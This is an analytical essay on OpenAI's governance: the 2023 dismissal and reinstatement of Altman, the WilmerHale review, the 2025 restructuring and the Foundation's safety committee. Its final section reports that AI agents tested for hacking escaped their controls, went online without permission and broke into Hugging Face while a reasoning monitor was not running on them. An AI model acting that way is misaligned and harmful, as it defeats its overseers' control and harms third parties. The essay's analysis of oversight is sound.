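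Altman could also influence who joined the board. Toner testified that he stalled on adding an AI safety expert and generally proposed candidates from commercial start-ups. The directors had considered four safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, and appointed none. Altman also suggested contributing several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician and former director whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea when the three outside directors objected. The disagreement over candidates does not by itself show bad faith, since a chief executive may sincerely think a board needs commercial experience. The proposed donation is harder to defend, because a director whose campaign Altman had helped fund would have been badly placed to oversee him.

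When Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had each testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman said he did not agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026), in its report of his cross-examination, says he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco) quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board". Most of the remaining disagreement is about his intentions. The four similar accounts make it less likely that every incident has an innocent explanation, but the witnesses are not independent, because they had worked together and some had shared their evidence with the others.

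### Sutskever's memo

The largest body of evidence that reached the directors was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He had described his concerns to the three outside directors, and one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever believed the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

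Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had seen a good deal at first hand. Her testimony supports the memo's general picture. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she told the court her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Sutskever also had some direct knowledge. He testified about an episode in the memo involving Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and said Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run.

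Much of the rest was hearsay. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he did not check that with Brockman. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety committee. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to the OpenAI employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

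He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not say that the experience had changed his opinion of Altman, and unchecked claims may still be true. But the directors' main document mixed what Murati had witnessed with what she had only heard, and they needed to separate the two before relying on it to remove the head of one of the world's most prominent companies.

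### A decision made in secret

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns (Fortune, 2026). He had not dealt with her or McCauley often that year. He then discussed the matter with the three outside directors, collected the screenshots and sent the directors the memo in an email that disappears after it is read, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to the whole board, which included Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

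The directors consulted few other people. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that they had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board once he suspected anything. Murati was a partial exception. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On the evening of the dismissal, Brockman wrote on social media that Murati had learned of the decision the night before. He also wrote that Sutskever told Altman of the decision on a video call at noon on Friday, with every director except Brockman present, and told Brockman a few minutes later. Altman had no chance to answer the charges before the directors decided.

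Secrecy had a reasonable purpose. The directors believed that Altman had already tried to remove one of them and had misreported the views of another, so they had grounds to expect him to resist. But secrecy also ruled out the simplest way to test their evidence, which was to show him the memo and hear his explanation. Nor could they safely question Kwon, Lightcap or the others, who all worked for him. The directors could have asked outside lawyers to interview witnesses confidentially before the vote. This would have increased the risk of a leak but given them stronger evidence than screenshots.

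The directors also misjudged how other people would react. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", although OpenAI's announcement had called it a "deliberative review". Sutskever, who later switched to supporting Altman's return, called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

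### The statement of 17 November

The board gave one reason for the dismissal in its announcement. It said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It also restated OpenAI's mission and thanked Altman for his contributions.

The board's statement gave no examples, so a reader could not tell whether Altman had misled the directors about safety, money or office politics, how often he had done it, or whether anyone had been in danger. It named Murati as interim chief executive without mentioning that she was a source of the evidence, and it included no reply from Altman because nobody had asked him for one. Of the five requirements for a judge, giving public reasons was the easiest for the board to meet, but it largely failed to do so.

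The directors may have had good motives for saying so little. Examples could have exposed Murati, and a section of the memo alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for her feedback. A specific accusation of lying would also have risked a lawsuit. But they could have described the ChatGPT launch or the startup fund without identifying any employee. Toner still declined to discuss details in December, when Fortune (2023) reported her first public account. She gave examples only the following May, long after the directors who dismissed Altman had failed to persuade OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2024) quoted her saying that he had withheld information and in some cases had been "outright lying to the board".

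### Why a lack of candour is hard to prove

A board of outsiders depends for most of its information on the chief executive, who decides what goes into its briefings. Its other likely informants usually work for him. McCauley said that when she joined in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investor pressure. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them.

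To prove that a chief executive has not been candid, directors have to establish what he knew, what he told them and whether the difference was deliberate. They can establish what he knew only if they have another source. In OpenAI's case the other sources were a social media post, a dinner conversation and a colleague's screenshots, none of which was a regular way for the board to learn of problems. Directors who discover things by accident cannot tell how much they have missed, so even a short list of minor omissions may justify serious concern. The same list can look trivial to an outsider who sees only the incidents.

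Intent is even harder to establish, and Altman's talk of misunderstandings is a natural defence. But the directors did not have to prove that he had lied before deciding that he should not run the company. If he repeatedly misled them through carelessness, they were just as unable to oversee him as if he had done it on purpose. Schizer testified that if Altman had skipped the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo and misled others about it, the board could not accept this even if the model later proved safe. The next model might not be safe, and directors who learn the truth only after a release cannot prevent it.

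This is a strong argument for dismissing a chief executive on weaker evidence than a court would require, but it does less to justify leaving the available evidence unchecked. The directors' dependence on Altman explains why they had so few facts, but some gaps in Sutskever's memo existed because nobody had asked an obvious question.

### How far it concerned safety or racing

Four of McCauley's six incidents related to safety. Three involved the joint safety board, and the fourth was the failure to appoint a safety expert as a director. Yet Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, and she later rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. Murati also described her criticisms of Altman as entirely about management. Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety more loosely at the trial, where, according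 to Reuters, he said it was not conducive to any grand goal, including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

These statements can be reconciled because the directors' complaint was about oversight. They said they could not tell how Altman was making decisions about safety, and none testified that the board dismissed him because a particular model was too dangerous. McCauley also objected to leaving such decisions to one chief executive when the public's welfare was at stake. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear way to test whether a model was safe, and recalled that the joint safety board's methods were slapdash at first. Better reporting would have helped, but even with an honest account of every review, the directors might not have known how much danger the company was creating.

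The record contains less evidence about racing. ChatGPT and the Indian test reached users before the directors knew about them, which is consistent with a company in a hurry, but the directors did not give haste as a reason for dismissing Altman. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Altman's reported excuse was that lawyers had cleared the model, not that a rival was close behind. The board therefore never ruled on his claim of necessity, and did not ask whether OpenAI's competitors were more dangerous than OpenAI or whether a slower schedule would have let them overtake it.

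The directors came closest to addressing that question after the dismissal, in a meeting with OpenAI's executives. The executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. If she was right, humanity could benefit without OpenAI surviving at the frontier, and the usual defence of racing fails for that company. Sutskever, who had voted with her to remove Altman, said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

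## How the dismissal was reversed and what the review concluded

The four directors who dismissed Altman could legally have kept him out for as long as they held their seats. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that all four had voted for the dismissal, and nobody else had a vote once Altman and Brockman were off the board. But by the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of them had agreed to give up their seats.

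### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive. She had less than a day to prepare, and warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but nobody had consulted it, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. At a staff meeting that day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript reported by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. By the end of the evening Brockman had resigned, as had Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers. McCauley testified that the directors also heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according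 to The Mendocino Voice.

Microsoft spent Saturday preparing to hire the people leaving OpenAI. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had the papers ready for a new subsidiary and could file them on Monday morning. OpenAI's directors discussed merging the company with Anthropic. Sutskever says in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that this happened on Saturday or Sunday, and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about it, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the merger, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

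On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors instead gave his job to Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, replacing Murati, who had held it for two days. Murati was keeping Altman informed, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* describes texts in which she told him that things looked "directionally very bad" for him and that a "rando Twitch guy" would take over. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to join them.

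Staff responded on Monday with a letter to the board, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed in full. They accused the directors of incompetence and threatened to move to Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was the former director whose political campaign Altman had considered supporting. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the letter. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

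Sutskever was one of them. He now said he deeply regretted what he had done, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning, but he did not resign as a director. The other three directors held out, and a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said they were willing to see how many employees would really leave.

The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also accepted an investigation, which Taylor would handle. The directors had failed to remove Altman, but they won some concessions by holding out. Staff had demanded that every director resign, yet one who had voted to dismiss Altman remained, and Altman would have no vote, for the time being, on his own supervision.

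### What the board was up against

Directors can appoint a chief executive, but they cannot make anyone work for him. If everyone who signed the letter had left, Shear would have had 23 employees. The threat may have been partly a bluff, since the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" but also that they would do so imminently. Ignoring it was still dangerous, because OpenAI could lose people even if few of them went to Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman was recruiting for his start-up, Inflection. Some customers had also begun to approach Anthropic and another rival, Cohere, so delay was weakening the company.

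Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff, and it had already committed $13 billion to the company, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and replace the shares they had been promised. The directors had no other source of money or computing power to make a better offer.

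Microsoft's position also weakened Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. She might have been right if closing the company would have stopped or slowed dangerous work. But in November 2023 the same researchers would probably have carried on at Microsoft, with much the same technology and outside the directors' control. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. The directors may not even have been free to close the company. GeekWire found that the terms of Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, gave it an effective veto over any merger or dissolution of the commercial company. If those terms still applied, the merger with Anthropic would probably have needed Microsoft's consent as well.

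Other investors were exploring legal action. A person at one venture fund said it could come "as soon as tomorrow", but did not specify what kind. The directors had a reasonable defence, because OpenAI had said when it set up its commercial arm that its mission took precedence over profit. But the law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that directors could pursue the interests of humanity while disregarding those of the commercial company's investors and employees. No court has ruled on that question in relation to the dismissal. Even a case that the directors won might have taken months, when they had only days to act.

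The board had no way to save the share sale. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees could not otherwise easily sell their shares, so the sale could have made many of them rich. The dismissal disrupted it, and the board could not make Thrive pay that price for a company that had lost Altman and might lose everyone else. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to bring him back. Employees could reasonably expect the sale to go ahead if he returned, and within days it was proceeding again.

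### Why the board gave way

Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and poor preparation did weaken the board's position. The directors appointed Murati as interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back, and they had to replace her within two days. According to Foley & Lardner, they also had no clear plan for communicating with employees and investors, so Altman and his associates took control of the story on social media. The need for secrecy partly explains the poor preparation, since an earlier warning to Microsoft might have reached Altman. But the directors told Murati of their decision the night before they announced it, and could have made sure then that she would defend it. Better planning might have given them a loyal successor and a calmer weekend, but OpenAI would have been just as dependent on Microsoft.

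The directors also lost support because they refused to explain themselves. Staff complained in the letter that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers either, and thought there might have been some "jealousies". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, worked out his own explanation. He told colleagues in a Sunday morning email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues. A quarrel between two executives is a much worse reason to dismiss one of them than deception of the board, but the directors said so little that people could easily believe the quarrel was the only reason.

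Still, fuller reasons might not have saved the directors. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman, and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots, so they knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Other employees might have reacted differently to the same evidence, but there is little reason to think it would have shocked most of them more than it shocked the two people who collected it.

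The evidence that employees acted for money is circumstantial. They had a strong financial reason to want Altman back before the share sale, and Foley & Lardner find it understandable that they would oppose anything that disrupted it. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion is further evidence of this motive, because the company evidently expected to have to replace employees' shares if it hired them. But employees may not have acted on it. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares, and that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the court. His original vote does not prove that he was indifferent to money, since he had not foreseen the revolt that put his shares at risk. Their value has grown since then, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he now puts his stake at about $7 billion.

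There is better evidence that many employees sincerely supported Altman. Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made its offer. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. The signatures added late on Monday are weaker evidence, because once several hundred colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being left behind at a company with no future.

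Dependence on Microsoft best explains why the revolt succeeded, though not why it began. Many employees were ready to leave on Friday, but the letter that nearly all the staff signed came only after Microsoft's offer, and they cited its assurance of jobs for everyone. Without that assurance, they would have had to scatter to OpenAI's rivals or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. Microsoft had defensive reasons for the offer. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to Microsoft's competitors. The directors could not keep Altman out without the consent of this one investor, which had offered over a weekend to hire the whole workforce.

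### The new directors

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its executives helped choose the new members. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Smith and Scott. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, according to a version of the texts released at the trial and reported by GeekWire. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and to William Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

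Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. He was formally right, but the directors were negotiating with Altman, who was checking names with Microsoft before he agreed to them. When Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it".

The change also altered the board's expertise. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with the maturity to make sure it "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. Warren and Trahan, both members of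 Congress, later described the result as "a dramatically different board" in a letter to Altman.

OpenAI had a case for appointing directors with different skills. Foley & Lardner note that the old board had plenty of technologists but nobody with deep experience of governing a company or even a nonprofit, and that it misjudged the balance of power inside OpenAI. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board during the company's contested sale to Musk, and Summers had held high office and sat on the boards of technology companies. Directors like these may be harder to outmanoeuvre. But they owed their seats to a settlement that had put Altman back in charge, and their first task was to find out whether he should have been dismissed.

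### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, to examine the dismissal. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer identified Taylor and Summers as the directors who had hired the firm. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. They investigated the problems that people had brought to the old board and others they found themselves. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

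WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It concluded that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that they had believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. The firm criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important parties, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

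These last two findings are compatible because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to do so. WilmerHale therefore left open whether dismissing Altman was wise. The Japan Times accurately reported that the inquiry had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal, but a quick reader could take this to mean that the lawyers had found no wrongdoing. If the board's statement gave the directors' real reasons, then they were not citing a lack of candour as a pretext, but it does not follow that Altman had misled them.

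WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. This finding is well supported, because Toner wrote after leaving the board that she and her colleagues "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune reported. But it does not settle the directors' complaint that Altman had not told them the truth about safety reviews, or show that OpenAI's products were safe.

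The special committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's return, and the board declared its full confidence in him and Brockman. It restored Altman's board seat and elected three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over", according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. He also apologised for not handling a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

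### The review as external judgment

WilmerHale had one large advantage over the directors whose decision it reviewed, because it did not have to work in secret. The directors had relied heavily on one memo, had not questioned many of the people it named and had never put the allegations to Altman. WilmerHale could question people on both sides and compare their accounts with the company's documents. Toner and McCauley took part. A firm that meant only to vindicate Altman could have said that the old board had abused its power or invented its reasons, but WilmerHale rejected both ideas. Taylor told reporters the review had found that the old directors acted in good faith.

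The texts of 21 November contain further evidence that the outcome was open. Smith warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry [Summers]", whom he called too mercurial to be a safe choice. Altman accepted Summers anyway. Sutskever, who had by then fallen out with both sides in turn, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. His opinion deserves only modest weight, because he felt too removed from the investigation to assess it, still owned shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

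The first objection to the review is that Altman had proposed the directors who commissioned it, after consulting the investor that had backed his return. O'Brien and Hadero also point out that Taylor's start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's Quora both relied partly on OpenAI's technology for their chatbots. None of this shows that anyone influenced the findings. But if the person under investigation and his most powerful supporter help select the people who hire the investigator, outsiders need to see the evidence before they can trust the result.

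The new board also probably could not have acted on a damning report. Employees had just threatened to quit over Altman's removal, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. WilmerHale's lawyers could investigate freely, but the directors who received their findings faced the same threat that had defeated the previous board. The new board could have dismissed Altman again only if the evidence had turned employees or Microsoft against him, and that would probably have required publishing it.

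The public got almost no reasons for the review's conclusion. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, observed that OpenAI's summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The summary contains no account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute or the startup fund, and no finding on whether Altman misled anyone about either. A reader cannot tell whether WilmerHale thought the complaints were false, true but minor, or serious but forgivable, because all three are consistent with the words "did not mandate removal".

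OpenAI, like the old board, had reason to be discreet, both to protect witnesses and to avoid lawsuits, but it could still have said which complaints the evidence supported. The public learned far more two years later from sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, in which the former directors described many of the incidents.

The old board dismissed Altman on incomplete evidence and could not make its decision last. The new board commissioned a thorough inquiry, and everyone with power over the company was content to let its decision stand, but it did not release the evidence. Neither board told the public what Altman had done.

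Some of the reforms OpenAI announced with the findings were more useful than the verdict. The company strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The old directors had learned of several problems by accident, and a hotline could let their successors hear about them without going through the chief executive. However, Altman was a director again, so he would sit on the board that received the hotline's most serious complaints about him.

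## OpenAI's oversight since the 2025 restructuring

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation and its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation gave up the nonprofit's control over the management of the business, but kept the power to choose the commercial company's directors and a separate say over safety. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation would keep these powers, and in return they did not object to the change.

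### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation controls the commercial company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors while it holds these shares, and it can also remove directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can elect directors. However, the Foundation's board may choose to give up the special shares.

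Other shareholders also have some power over directors. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the commercial board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. The coalition fears that investors could use this vote to remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission, although the Foundation would choose their replacements.

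The Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring (KPBS, 2025). OpenAI has since sold more shares, and Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the stake may have shrunk to about 22 per cent, worth some $190 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this rewards speed over caution. The money would go to charity and not to the directors, but a director might still justify a risky release by the medical research it would fund.

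OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. A racing leader therefore cannot properly justify a risky release to the board by saying that investors need it, but he can still argue that a more dangerous company will get ahead without the release, because that argument is about the mission.

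The OpenAI Charter, which the memorandum obliges the company to publish, limits that claim. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI kept this promise, it could race only against developers it considered careless. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

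### Nearly identical boards

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the commercial company would have run itself while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. But Aprill doubts that directors who serve on both boards will use the powers they kept. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said.

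In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the commercial company's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. If the Foundation's directors voted on whether to remove the commercial board for neglecting safety, those nine would be voting on their own removal.

Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run companies that build on OpenAI's models, David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that buy its products, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 even though his company was already a customer, so such ties don't necessarily decide a director's vote. But the commercial board itself decides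 whether a tie compromises a director's independence. According to KPBS, OpenAI did not answer when the news organisation CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

### From risk assessment to release

OpenAI uses its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group works out how the model might cause severe harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It judges whether the model's abilities have crossed one of the framework's thresholds and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then intervene.

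At the second step, the chief executive decides whether his own claim of necessity is valid. The advisory group can tell him he is wrong, but it is part of the company he runs and cannot overrule him. The committee is the only body in this process that he does not manage.

OpenAI has been slow to update the framework. By September 2026 it had not revised it since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also intended to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, and had set out no safeguards for such models. In August it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at that level in hacking, and only then began to write the safeguards. It did pause some of Astra's training and testing in the meantime, which Not For Private Gain acknowledges as a sign that the framework still had some force.

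### The committee's powers

The committee belongs to the Foundation and not to the commercial company. The memorandum gives it these powers:

- to oversee and review how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models;
- to approve or refuse the commercial company's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation;
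- to require measures that reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's risk thresholds would permit release.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the commercial board. The chair may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its members regularly get, plus anything else they learn about safety.

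The power to halt a release that the thresholds allow is particularly valuable, because the company wrote the thresholds. The right of approval is harder to assess because it depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The committee's wider authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution, which is also unpublished. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal testing, during which a dangerous model can already do harm. Halting either may count as "actions relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not said how it interprets the phrase.

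Altman served on the committee in 2024 with Taylor, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's announcement when Kolter joined. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left that September. Kolter now chairs the committee, and for some time he was the only director to sit solely on the Foundation's board.

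The second is Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a Foundation director, a member of the committee and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. His appointment appears to fulfil a promise to have two Foundation-only directors within a year, one of the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and was one of the four safety researchers whom the old board considered in 2023 but never appointed. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.

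Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put his subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he lists slowing down among the steps a developer can take to reduce it. Such a director is unlikely to accept a necessity claim merely because a chief executive makes it. But he has one vote, and he told readers to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and not to take his joining as an endorsement.

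### Two delays

Outsiders can verify very little of what the committee does. The best evidence comes from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. The old board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, so a committee that reviews models before launch and sometimes delays them is a clear improvement.

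Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public still does not know when or why the committee used its authority. The delays may have come before the restructuring, because the committee already had its powers in 2024. No public record has emerged of the committee stopping a release altogether. The lack of resistance is encouraging, but it may only mean that the delays were short and did the company little harm. If a rival were about to release a similar model, waiting would hurt the company much more, and the chief executive could argue that it was necessary to go ahead.

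The committee may also lack the staff to examine such a claim. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company he oversees. Committee members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had safety research staff, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the commercial company "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the Foundation does no research, but he did not mention its duty to supervise.

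The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and access to models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this provision to have technical staff check the company's claims about a model, but whether it has done so is not public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

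In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

The episode exposed a gap in the committee's information. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. Kolter is entitled to see what the commercial board sees, but that would not have helped if the warning never reached the board. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about any of the earlier problems.

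The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so the committee had no release to halt. The committee could have prevented the break-in only by using its less clearly defined powers over testing, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI already had a system for this but was not running it on these agents. OpenAI later found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

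After the attack, OpenAI announced a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In late August it published a long technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. The public learned far more from these than it had from WilmerHale's review of the 2023 dismissal. Senator Josh Hawley still complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some redactions may be justified, since a full account could help other attackers.

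OpenAI did not mention the committee in its public summary of the findings. The company said that it had paused training of its newest models, at "significant cost", and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing the summary. Someone had to decide that the safeguards were good enough and that it was not worth waiting longer. A company leading the AI race most needs an outside judge for this kind of decision, but the public does not know whether the committee made it, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

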